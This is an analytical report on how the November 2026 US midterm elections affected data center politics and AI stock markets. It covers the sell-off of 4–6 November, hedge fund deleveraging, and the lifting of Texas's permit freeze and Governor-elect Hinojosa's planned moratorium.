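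Campaigns clearly thought the issue would help them. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reported that data centers featured in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television ads. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. These reports don't isolate the effect of data centers, because Democrats were also attacking Republicans over prices and corruption. But politicians' beliefs about that effect matter to investors even if they are wrong, because a governor who thinks Husted lost his seat over data centers has a reason to restrict them.

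Climate Power, an advocacy group, released a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, and many may already have preferred that party.

### Newsweek's comparison of members of Congress

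Newsweek looked at which members of Congress lost and did not ask voters for their reasons. It had rated every member on a scorecard from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election (87%) were boosters. It also described two of the five defeated Republican senators as "60 percent", although two out of five is 40%.

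Mollman later summarized the analysis as showing that members who supported data centers were more likely to lose than colleagues who opposed them. Party alone could explain this. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the scorecard for data centers, and Democrats 1.97. In an election that went badly for Republicans, almost any position that most of them shared would be more common among the losers than among the winners.

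A comparison within the Republican Party would be more useful, but it would need the number of boosters who won as well as the number who lost. Newsweek's figure of 87% could be correct whether or not boosters lost more often than other Republicans. Suppose 220 House Republicans ran for re-election and 190 of them were boosters. Then 13 of the 190 boosters lost, or 6.8%, almost the same rate as the other Republicans, who lost two of 30 races, or 6.7%. If only 110 were boosters, 11.8% of them lost, compared with 1.8% of the others.

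Even a large difference could be due to the districts the members represented. Several of the defeated boosters, including Gabe Evans of Colorado and Ryan Mackenzie of Pennsylvania, held closely divided seats that were vulnerable in any Democratic wave. A better test would be whether Republicans who supported data centers lost more votes than Republicans in similar districts who didn't.

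## The markets from 4 to 6 November

US stock markets rose on the day after the election, fell steeply on Thursday 5 November and recovered a little on Friday. News reports cited three indexes for these moves. The Dow Jones Industrial Average tracks 30 large companies, and the S&P 500 tracks about 500. The Nasdaq Composite covers almost every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, including many in technology.

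The daily figures below come from Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*, AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) and AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures and compares Friday's close with Tuesday's, the last close before the election results came in.

| Index | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Tuesday to Friday |
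|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | +1.1% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | +0.3% | −2.5% |
| Dow | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% | −1.0% |

The Dow gained 1,569 points on Wednesday and lost 1,833 on Thursday, which left it only about 264 points below its close on election day.

### Wednesday: hyperscalers rose and suppliers fell

On Wednesday the Dow had its biggest rise after a midterm election since 1982. Of its 30 companies, only Nvidia, the oil company Chevron and the machinery maker Caterpillar fell.

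Much of the rally had little to do with data centers. PBS News' *U.S. stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points* (2026) reported that Wall Street generally prefers split control of Washington, and that Brent crude had dropped below $100 a barrel for the first time in nearly a month. Solar companies, dollar stores and hospital owners were among the biggest gainers.

AI shares split into two groups. Microsoft rose 6.7%, Amazon 6.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3.2%. Meta gained 1.4%, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *“蓝色浪潮”下美科技巨头股价狂飙* (2026). These four companies and Apple, which rose 5.3%, together added nearly $1 trillion in market value.

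Shares of many companies that supply data centers or rent them out fell on the same day. The Texas power producer Vistra lost 13.8%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling systems, lost 12.9%. CoreWeave fell 9.9%, the data center operator Applied Digital 6.7% and Nvidia 3.2%.

Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026) said limits on construction might help hyperscalers by saving them cash and making the data centers they already owned more valuable.

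The big technology companies planned more than $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from roughly $400 billion the year before, and had begun to borrow heavily. If restrictions delayed 5% of that spending, the companies would hold on to $37 billion in cash for longer. The investor Steve Weiss told CNBC that investors saw the Democratic victory "as forced control on CapEx".

Art Hogan, chief market strategist at the investment firm B. Riley Wealth, argued that existing data centers were worth more because companies would no longer build too many. If a moratorium keeps new data centers from opening while demand grows, the owners of existing ones can charge more for computing power. A neocloud that has borrowed to expand can't benefit in the same way if most of its capacity is still waiting for permits.

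The scarcity explanation fits Wednesday's prices better than the cash explanation. Microsoft gained the most, although Reuters described it as the notable exception to the strain on cash, with $18.6 billion in cash flow. Meta rose slightly less than the S&P 500. Any extra cash would also come late, because the new governors hadn't taken office and most of the year's spending had already happened.

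Neither reason fully explains Apple's gain, since Apple had avoided heavy spending on AI. It could still benefit from a slowdown, because AI companies' demand for memory chips had raised its costs. Its shares may also have risen simply because most large companies' shares did.

Losses also varied among suppliers. Lange (2026) argued in *Steve Weiss Says the Midterms Just Put a Lid on AI Spending* that chipmakers fell less than Vistra and Vertiv because they can sell the same processors to a project in another state or country. That is a good explanation for Vistra, since a power plant in Texas can't move, but Vertiv can ship cooling equipment elsewhere and its shares fell almost as far. On Thursday the pattern reversed, and chipmakers had some of the largest losses.

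### Thursday: the sell-off spread

Most stocks were rising on Thursday morning, according to AP, but they quickly lost those gains. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite was down 1,285 points by early afternoon. The index closed down 1,421.52 points at 24,315.00, so about 90% of the day's fall had happened by the time of the CBS report.

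All three indexes had their worst day since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The Nasdaq Composite closed 11.9% below its 6 October record, which put it in a correction (a fall of more than 10% from a recent peak).

Most of the losses in the table below come from AP and from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Micron figure is from Mollman, and the semiconductor index figure is from *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report on KSL.

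| Group | Company or index | Change on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | AMD | −17.3% |
| | Micron | −17% |
| | Philadelphia semiconductor index | −12.3% |
| | Nvidia | −9.3% |
| Neoclouds | Nebius | −15% |
| | CoreWeave | −9.8% |
| Data center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN | Each fell more than 14% |
| Power and turbines | GE Vernova | −7.5% |
| | Constellation Energy | −2.5% |
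| Hyperscalers | Microsoft | −3.6% |
| | Amazon | −2.2% |
| | Alphabet | −2.2% |

The semiconductor index, which tracks a group of chipmakers, had its worst day in roughly six and a half years. AMD's fall was especially abrupt because its shares had risen 1% on Wednesday, after it reported better results than analysts expected and strong demand from data centers.

Chipmakers also dragged down the indexes because they had grown so large. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite give more weight to companies with a higher market value, so a 9.3% fall in Nvidia lowers them much more than the same fall in a small company. AP called Nvidia by far the heaviest weight on the S&P 500 that day.

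All 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell. Tesla lost 11% and SpaceX 9%, partly because investors feared that a Democratic Congress would investigate Elon Musk's companies, according to NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026). Qualcomm fell 9.5% after reporting disappointing results.

CNN said the hyperscalers fell because investors had changed their minds and probably now saw restrictions as harmful to these companies. NPR pointed out that companies such as Meta and Alphabet need more data centers to keep developing AI.

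But the hyperscalers in the table fell less than the S&P 500, and they didn't lose all of Wednesday's gains. Combining the two days' percentage changes gives:

| Company | Wednesday | Thursday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2.2% | +3.8% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −3.6% | +2.9% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2.2% | +0.9% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
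| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |

After the two days of trading, these three hyperscalers were still worth more than before the election, while the companies that sell them chips or compete with them to rent out computing power were worth less. Thursday's trading only partly reversed Wednesday's shift toward the largest companies.

### Volatility, bonds and default insurance

The VIX, an index of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month, rose roughly 70% on Thursday, its biggest one-day rise in almost two years. It is calculated from the prices of options, which investors can buy to protect themselves against a fall, so it jumps when many of them want protection at once.

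Some investors bought US government bonds instead. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer gets, falls when demand pushes up its price. The yield on the 10-year Treasury fell from 4.90% late on Wednesday to 4.84% on Thursday, its lowest in two months. It had been 4.95% on election night and above 5.30% in October.

Lower Treasury yields usually make borrowing cheaper for companies too, but investors were becoming more worried about CoreWeave's debt. The price of a five-year credit default swap, which insures against the company failing to repay, reached a record 1,267.9 basis points (12.679%) on Thursday. At that price, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt would cost about $1.27 million a year.

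That price implies a default risk of about 21% a year (12.68% ÷ 0.6), on the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default. Investors probably expect a lower risk, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking it on. Insurance against an Intel default also reached a record price, but at 149.7 basis points it cost less than an eighth as much.

Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen by half or more since 6 October, so the record price reflects weeks of worry as well as Thursday's news.

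### The reaction in Asia

Asian markets close before New York opens, so their Thursday session followed Wednesday's US trading. South Korea's Kospi fell 5.3% and Japan's Nikkei 225 fell 1.8%, even though the main US indexes had just risen. Investors in Seoul appear to have paid more attention to the falls in US chip and data center shares, which matter a great deal to a market with large memory makers such as SK Hynix.

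Indexes in Tokyo and Seoul both dropped about 6% on Friday, after the US sell-off. Over the two sessions, the Kospi lost about 11% and the Nikkei about 8%. Both had risen more than 20% earlier in the year. Germany's DAX, which has fewer AI companies, lost 1.9% on Friday.

### Where the $2.5 trillion figure comes from

Reuters reported that the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion on Thursday, while CNN attributed the same loss to the Nasdaq Composite. NPR reported that the sell-off wiped out more than $2 trillion but did not specify which Nasdaq index.

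On Thursday the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.36%, its worst day since March 2020, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.52%. The Nasdaq 100 fell further because big technology companies make up more of it. It contains 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, while the Composite includes those companies and thousands of smaller ones.

The Composite includes every company in the Nasdaq 100, so its dollar loss, unlike its percentage loss, must have been at least as large unless its other companies gained value overall. Such a gain is unlikely on a day when every sector of the S&P 500 fell. If, for example, the other companies were worth $6 trillion and fell 2%, they would add $0.12 trillion to the loss, bringing the Composite's total to about $2.6 trillion.

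The $2.5 trillion loss is more likely to refer to the Nasdaq 100 than to the Nasdaq Composite. Reuters described the Nasdaq 100 as an index of the biggest companies within the broader one and gave its percentage fall in the same sentence as the $2.5 trillion, so it is unlikely to have confused the two. Sunny K S also attributed the loss to the Nasdaq 100, though that article may have relied on the same source. The Straits Times' headline shortened the name to "Nasdaq", which readers could easily take to mean the better-known Composite.

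CNN's figure is probably only slightly too low, which its word "roughly" allows for. NPR's figure is correct for either index. About $1 trillion of the loss came from the "Magnificent Seven", a group of big technology companies that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Tesla.

The $2.5 trillion loss is also measured from Wednesday's higher prices. If the Composite lost about that much on Thursday, its 1.44% gain on Wednesday was worth around $0.6 trillion, so the net loss since election day was about $1.9 trillion. These figures are changes in the shares' market value. The companies didn't lose that much cash, although a lower share price makes it harder for them to raise money by selling new shares.

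### Friday: a partial recovery

The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.09% on Friday, to 24,579.42. That recovered about a fifth of Thursday's loss, as the percentages show:

1. If the index starts at 100, a fall of 5.52% takes it to 94.48.
2. A rise of 1.09% from there adds 1.03 points (94.48 × 0.0109).
3. Dividing 1.03 by the 5.52 points lost gives 18.7%.

Measured in points, the result is almost the same. The index regained 264.43 of the 1,421.52 points it had lost, or 18.6%. A full recovery would have needed a rise of 5.84%, which is larger than the percentage fall because the index was starting from a lower level.

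The S&P 500 recovered only about 7% of its lost points, and more of its stocks fell than rose. The Dow fell again. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points in Tech Rebound* put the week's losses at 3.4% for the Nasdaq Composite, 2.7% for the S&P 500 and 0.9% for the Dow.

Some of the companies that had fallen furthest recovered much more than the indexes. AMD rose about 11% and CoreWeave 6.3%, each regaining more than half of Thursday's loss. Nvidia gained 2.8% and Micron 5.1%, each regaining roughly a quarter.

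Some gains followed news from the companies themselves. IREN jumped 20% after it reported better results than analysts expected and announced two new contracts. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, rose 8.2% after it announced plans to buy back up to $25 billion of its shares.

Microsoft's shares fell 1% after reports that it planned to use fewer neoclouds. The 10-year Treasury yield rose slightly to 4.86% after the government reported that employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, far more than the 59,000 that economists had expected.

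## Whether the election caused the fall

Most news reports blamed the sell-off on the election. Their explanation has four steps:

1. Democrats won offices that control approvals for data centers.
2. The winners will restrict construction.
3. The restrictions will delay a large amount of new capacity.
4. The delay will cut suppliers' sales and strain companies that borrowed to build.

The first step is mostly true of the governors but mostly untrue of Congress, which has little control over individual projects. Share prices can't establish whether the second and third steps are right, because they reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. They are more useful for the fourth step, since they show which companies investors thought would suffer and when investors changed their minds. The timing helps separate the election's effect from that of other news.

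### Which shares fell first and furthest

If fear of restrictions caused the selling, companies that depend on new US data centers should have fallen first, and they did. On Wednesday Vistra, Vertiv and CoreWeave lost roughly 10% to 14% while the S&P 500 rose. Vistra is the best evidence for the election explanation, because it produces power in Texas, which had just elected a governor who promised a moratorium. No other news that week explains why Vistra fell so far on a day when most large companies gained.

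Thursday's prices don't fit the election explanation as well. Chipmakers such as AMD and Micron fell much further than GE Vernova or Constellation Energy. Because chipmakers can sell elsewhere, state moratoriums alone should have hurt them less than companies that power American data centers. Earlier gains in chip shares may explain their larger drop. Analysts and fund managers cited by The Straits Times weren't entirely surprised by the declines, given how much many of these shares had gained.

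Traders blamed the election at the time. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, pointed to the governorships Democrats had won and said "the slowdown of the data center buildout is the real key theme". Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management expected difficulties for data centers that still needed permits. President Trump also wrote that the market crashed because Democrats "had a big Tuesday", though he had an obvious interest in blaming them.

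These statements are weak evidence on their own, because people asked to explain a crash tend to pick the biggest story of the week. The warnings from October are better evidence, because Morgan Stanley and others said before the vote that a Democratic sweep would be the worst result for AI shares. But they predicted only the direction of the move, and nothing close to its size.

### The slide before the vote

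Based on daily closes, the Nasdaq Composite was already about 8% below its 6 October record on election day, so roughly two-thirds of its decline up to Thursday came before vote counting began. Thursday's fall was the index's fifth of more than 500 points since mid-October.

Some of the October selling could have been about the election, since investors knew that Democrats might win. But they had other worries, such as US interest rates, which had climbed late in the summer and made borrowing more expensive for neoclouds. CoreWeave's shares had started falling long before rates climbed, and by Thursday they were down 76% from their June 2025 peak, according to KSL.

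Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to justify what companies were spending on it. Michael Ball, a macro strategist at Bloomberg News, said that in October investors stopped seeing this spending as "a growth engine" and began to worry about financing and free cash flow. In *Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?*, Thoelcke (2026) quotes him as also listing electricity problems and "NIMBYism", or opposition to construction near one's home, among the worries. Investors were therefore already worried about local opposition in October, and the election made that worry worse.

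Interest rates and doubts about AI spending don't explain why the market fell so far on 5 November in particular. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds dropped that day, which should have helped borrowers a little. The day's economic news was also fairly good, with fewer Americans filing for unemployment benefits and productivity growing faster than economists had expected (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The October worries better explain why the market was so fragile, since a delay would hurt heavily indebted companies most.

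### Company news in the same week

Qualcomm missed analysts' estimates on Wednesday and said that the high cost of memory chips was hurting its sales. Intel had given similar guidance the week before. This explains why Qualcomm's shares fell 9.5% on Thursday, but not why Micron's fell, because Micron makes memory and benefits when the price is high. If data center construction slowed, AI companies would buy less memory, which would hurt Micron and probably help Qualcomm.

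Investors were still rewarding some good results. Shares of AppLovin, an advertising technology company, rose 31% on Thursday after it beat expectations. AMD's shares plunged even though it had also beaten expectations. One difference is that AMD's growth depends on companies continuing to build data centers.

The news about Microsoft is a stronger rival explanation. Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds, and Bloomberg reported on Thursday that Microsoft was tightening oversight of projects from Nebius, IREN and Nscale. It was dropping some projects it considered risky and debating whether to sign new agreements, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). IREN's Texas site was running late, and its wiring had raised concern. Microsoft was complaining about delays and rising costs, so the news would have been bad for neoclouds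 whoever won the election.

Bloomberg's report may have come too late to start the selling. US stocks had lost more than $2 trillion by 10:30 a.m. in New York, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026). A summary of Bloomberg's report on a Chinese news site, *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (格隆汇, 2026), is timestamped 10:46 a.m. New York time. Bloomberg must have published before then, but perhaps only minutes before.

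Another Microsoft story did come out before the market opened. Reuters reported that the company had declined an option on 700 megawatts of computing capacity at Nscale's planned Texas campus. The option might have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, but Microsoft had decided months earlier and was keeping its existing agreement there, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026).

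Investors already had reason to think that Microsoft was losing patience. In October it had reportedly pulled out of an Nscale data center in England (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that late deliveries by neoclouds had kept its spending below expectations. Microsoft cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), published by the Russian site ServerNews.

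The Microsoft news probably explains part of the fall in Nebius and IREN. It is a poor explanation for the fall in Nvidia and AMD, because Microsoft will still need chips if it moves its computing from a neocloud's data centers to its own.

### Forced selling by hedge funds

Hedge funds invest money for institutions and wealthy people, and many borrow to buy more shares than their clients' money would cover. The debt can force them to sell when prices fall. For example, a fund has $100 million from clients, borrows another $100 million and buys $200 million of shares. Its lenders let it hold up to $2 of shares for each dollar of clients' money.

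1. The shares fall 10%, so the fund's holdings are worth $180 million.
2. It still owes $100 million, which leaves $80 million for its clients.
3. At $2 per dollar, it may now hold only $160 million of shares.
4. It has to sell $20 million of them, even if its managers think they are cheap.

Those sales push prices down further, and other funds then reach their own limits.

Funds sold heavily that week. Goldman Sachs lends to many of them and publishes figures on its US clients that buy some shares and bet against others. Their gross leverage, which adds the two kinds of position together, fell by 8.7 percentage points to 207.5% of clients' money in the week to 6 November. This was the largest weekly drop since March 2020, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026). Net leverage, which subtracts the bets against shares, fell by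 3.7 points to 43.3%. Together these figures imply that for every $100 of clients' money, the funds' shareholdings fell from about $132 to about $125.

Morgan Stanley's figures are similar. Net leverage at comparable US funds fell five points in a single session that week, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*.

The selling had started a month earlier. In five sessions from 8 to 14 October, hedge funds sold as much AI stock as they had bought, net, since the start of 2025 (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*). After the mid-October cuts, technology still made up 23.5% of net holdings across Goldman's hedge fund clients (EconoTimes' *Goldman Hedge Fund Clients Make Sharpest Proportional Tech Cut Since 2016*, 2026). On 22 October, funds sold technology shares at their fastest pace in two years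 (Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds accelerate tech selling as Goldman questions AI trade*).

By November some funds were in serious trouble. Vara, which specializes in AI, lost 33% in October alone. Engineers Gate, a firm with about $4 billion, was closing most of one strategy and keeping only five of its portfolio managers, according to International Business Times' *Hedge Funds Slashed Jobs and Dumped Trades After Market's Thursday Rout* (2026). A firm that closes a strategy generally sells the shares in it, regardless of who wins an election.

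Forced selling explains some things that the election doesn't. Funds that needed cash would have sold the shares they owned most of, such as those of chipmakers, whether or not the chipmakers' customers were in Texas. Forced selling could also explain why AMD regained more than half of its loss the next day, since a share that falls because funds need cash may recover once they have raised it.

But the data don't show whether a fund had to sell or chose to. EconoTimes warns that reported worry about politics isn't evidence that politics caused the selling, and the same caution applies to forced selling. Leverage also forces funds to sell only after prices have started to fall. The election is the most plausible cause of that initial fall, so it makes more sense to combine the two explanations than to choose between them.

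### Why the biggest fall came a day late

Investors knew on Wednesday morning that Democrats had won Congress and the Texas governorship. Bloomberg Television reported that Hinojosa had pledged to halt data center approvals, and EconoTimes had repeated the story by 11:14 a.m. New York time. The Nasdaq Composite still closed up 1.4% that day.

The timing of Thursday's crash is the biggest problem for the election explanation. Share prices usually react to important news within minutes, and the main reports of the crash don't mention any new election result from the night before.

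One answer is that the reaction began on Wednesday, the day after the election, when shares in the companies most directly involved in building data centers fell. The rise in the indexes hid their losses. Asian investors then sold chip shares overnight. South Korea's exchange halted trading during the session, and Taiwan's main index fell 3.2%. American investors had seen the selling in Asia before New York opened on Thursday.

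Investors may also have needed a day to work out what the results meant. They could decide quickly to buy shares because Washington would be divided, but estimating how a permit freeze in Texas would affect a memory maker's sales in 2028 takes longer.

Ball's explanation depends on his claim that funds were rebuilding positions on Wednesday, which he said made Thursday's opening "a sucker punch". A fund that had just bought back its AI shares with borrowed money would have been quick to sell them again.

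All of these answers are plausible, but people came up with them after the fact, and an explanation that works equally well whether shares fall on Wednesday or Thursday is hard to disprove. The election therefore convincingly explains Wednesday's split between winners and losers, but it is a less certain explanation for Thursday's much larger fall.

### Whether a delay could justify the size of the fall

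The semiconductor index fell about 12% on Thursday. A simple calculation shows how much harm investors would have to fear from the election to justify that drop. The numbers used in the calculation are hypothetical and don't come from any analyst.

A share is worth the cash the company will earn in future, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. Suppose restrictions delay 30% of a chipmaker's future cash flows by one year and leave the rest alone:

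fall in value = 0.30 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.10) = 2.7%

That is less than a quarter of the actual fall, even on a generous assumption. UBS analysts estimated that potential pauses put about 30% of expected US capacity additions in 2028 at risk. Their figure covers one year in one country, while a chipmaker sells worldwide and will keep selling for decades.

To get to 12%, investors would have to believe something worse. Sales might never happen, because a customer cancels or runs out of money. The company might grow more slowly for good. Or investors might see its future as riskier and demand a higher return, which raises the discount rate. For a company whose cash flows grow at a steady rate forever, the effect of the last two is easy to calculate:

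value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The table starts from a discount rate of 10% and, in the last two rows, growth of 5% a year.

| What investors come to expect | Fall in value |
|---|---|
| 30% of cash flows arrive one year late | 2.7% |
| 30% of cash flows arrive three years late | 7.5% |
| 10% of cash flows never arrive, and another 20% arrive one year late | 11.8% |
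| Growth falls from 5% to 4.3% a year | 12.3% |
| The discount rate rises from 10% to 10.7% | 12.3% |

A one-year pause would justify far less than the actual fall, but a small, permanent change in growth or risk would be enough to justify it, so the size of the fall doesn't rule out the election as the cause. Hinojosa's moratorium had no end date, and an investor could reasonably have expected other states to copy it. But doubts about whether AI spending pays off could cause the same small change in growth, and share prices can't show which of the two investors had in mind.

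Debt magnifies the losses that delays cause shareholders. Suppose a neocloud has $100 of assets and owes $80, so its shares are worth $20. If a delay lowers the value of its assets by 2.7%, the shares lose $2.70, or 13.5%. That is close to Nebius's 15% fall on Thursday. Debt doesn't help explain the falls in Nvidia and AMD, which have far less of it relative to their value.

### Overreaction or healthy slowdown

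Dan Ives, a partner at Yorkville Ives & Co., thought investors had badly overreacted. He told Mollman on Friday that they were treating technology shares as if the Democratic victory would end the AI buildout, "and it will not!" He compared the sell-off to those of March 2020 and April 2025, which he called "golden buying opportunities". Ives is an investor, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether others should buy.

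Ives is almost certainly right that the buildout will continue, but as the table shows, slightly slower growth would be enough to justify a 12% fall. His comparison with April 2025 is also doubtful, because President Trump had announced the tariffs that caused that crash and could pause them himself, whereas no single person can undo the results of a dozen state elections.

Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, made a more cautious version of the same argument. He called the week's moves a knee-jerk reaction and said that technology shares were becoming better value for patient investors.

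Investors who bought immediately had a bad month. By 23 November the Nasdaq 100 was 19.8% below its October peak, and Nvidia had just lost 23% in a week, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*. *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 then had its best week since April 2025. Most of the reasons Hedgeweek gives for the later losses, such as the prospect of higher interest rates, investigations into Nvidia and a record share sale by the AI company Anthropic, have little to do with data center permits. The losses therefore count against Ives's timing more than against his view of the election.

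Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, welcomed the slowdown. He told CNN that the buildout had been "too frenzied and speculative" and that it was better to let air out of the bubble than to let it burst. If companies are building more than customers will pay for, stopping some projects early would save a lot of money.

Nvidia's data center revenue had risen 117% in a year, but that doesn't show he is wrong. The figure measures what companies spend on chips, which would grow just as much in a bubble until it burst. A better objection is that permit freezes don't single out wasteful projects. A freeze could stall a Texas campus with signed customers while a speculative one in another state goes ahead.

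The slowdown could also cause the kind of crash that Yardeni wants to avoid. If a delay pushed one of the larger neoclouds into default, lenders would probably charge the others more, including those whose projects were on time.

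## From the election to early December: permits resume in Texas and the winners state their plans

Governor Abbott's freeze on environmental permits for data centers ended less than two weeks after he lost to Gina Hinojosa. On Friday 13 November, his office told TCEQ, the state's environmental agency, that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect their neighbors. By the following Monday, TCEQ was issuing permits again, according to Mesa.

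Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would lift the freeze on 4 November, and he lifted it nine days later. Developers had reason to expect it to end anyway. The day after the vote, Kearney and Crooks (2026) reported in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* that the freeze was due to expire soon and that ERCOT's audit would probably finish at the end of 2026. But Abbott ended the freeze before ERCOT reported its findings.

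### The agency's explanation and its critics

TCEQ spokesperson Laura Lopez said the agency had "resumed its normal permit review process" and would evaluate applications under existing state and federal law. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune article reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror, points out that Abbott's September letter had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". On 5 November, ERCOT told the state's utility commission that 433 of 465 projects had replied to its questions, which it considered enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis for the final report".

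Collecting replies did not complete the review. ERCOT plans to report its findings on 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. A 93% response rate is enough to estimate the total water Texas data centers will use, but TCEQ approves projects one at a time, and replies were missing for 32 of them. Abbott had also told TCEQ to wait for a separate audit by the Texas Water Development Board, which TCEQ did not mention in its explanation.

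Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen, the advocacy group that had caught TCEQ approving permits in October, objected that the agency hadn't shared ERCOT's results with communities or explained how it would use them in its decisions. The group called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign. Sam Law of FracTracker Alliance, Public Citizen's partner in the October investigation, said Texans were tired of "political theatre" and again asked for a true moratorium.

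Guerra's objection is strong because Abbott had said that TCEQ would need to consider the audits' results. The agency's best defense is that most of ERCOT's questions have little to do with TCEQ's permits. An air permit depends on the turbines' emissions, and TCEQ probably can't refuse one over a developer's tax break or plans for a noisy building. But if so, Abbott had little reason to make permits wait for the audits.

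One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant at Starbase, SpaceX's site in the Rio Grande Valley. The plant's 35 turbines would produce about 750 megawatts for a proposed $24 billion data center project. That is nearly as much power as the Three Mile Island reactor would supply to Microsoft.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had supported Abbott and spent about $224 million on Texas politics during the election cycle, most of it on the Republican Senate candidate. The timing doesn't show that SpaceX received a favor, though it looks bad. An air permit for 35 turbines takes much longer than a few days to review, so TCEQ had probably done most of the work before the freeze ended.

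Abbott remains governor until 19 January 2027, which gives TCEQ about nine weeks from 16 November to issue permits before Hinojosa can intervene. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen called the permitting in this period a "lame-duck-permitting push", because Abbott has lost the election but not yet left office. They expected it to make Democrats demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa, making an early deal between her and developers less likely.

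The permits change what each side wants from a deal. A developer who gets a permit in December has less reason to offer Hinojosa anything, while one still waiting in January faces a governor whose supporters feel cheated. Public opinion also gives her little reason to back down. In an October poll by the University of Houston, 79% of likely Texas voters supported limits on the number of data centers.

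### What Hinojosa can do, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT plans to report its findings |
| 17 December 2026 | The utility commission plans to discuss them |
| 12 January 2027 | The legislature convenes |
| 19 January 2027 | Hinojosa takes office |
| 1 September 2027 | Most laws passed in the spring take effect |

On her first day, Hinojosa can cancel or replace Abbott's directives. She can also choose which commissioners chair the utility commission and TCEQ. But she can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the Texas Senate, which Republicans still control, must confirm them, so at first she will depend on commissioners Abbott appointed.

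During the campaign, Hinojosa wanted Abbott to call a special session immediately. The legislature will have been meeting for a week when she takes office, so she will need a special session only if the regular session ends without the laws she wants.

New Texas laws generally take effect on 1 September unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date. Hinojosa has promised to keep her moratorium until her laws pass, which leaves unclear whether it would continue through the summer. If the legislature passes her protections in May and she lifts the moratorium then, TCEQ could spend three months approving projects under the old rules. If she waits until the new rules take effect, the moratorium will last more than seven months.

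Repealing the sales-tax exemption should be the easiest part of her program. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, announced a repeal bill on 10 November and called the growing loss of revenue "unsustainable", according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026). By late November, 23 of the Texas Senate's 31 members supported it, enough to pass the bill there and to reach the two-thirds vote needed in each chamber for it to take effect early. The House would still have to agree.

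The wording of the repeal matters more to developers than the number of supporters. Ending the exemption for future projects would change where companies build. If the repeal also covered the 138 facilities that already have the exemption, it would raise the cost of replacing their chips, which their owners had expected to buy tax-free for 20 years.

Since winning, Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN. "I hate the way they are taking advantage of Texas." She told a Houston television station that Texas had always been pro-business, but companies would now need to form a partnership that benefits Texans. On Fox News, she said she looked forward to working with Musk on the same condition.

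These statements are friendlier than her campaign speeches, in which she accused data centers of "guzzling up all our water", but in them she doesn't withdraw or shorten the moratorium. They suggest that she sees it as a way to get better terms, which fits the laws she proposed. Developers would be more reassured if she gave them a list of conditions and a date.

### Whether a governor can order TCEQ to withhold permits

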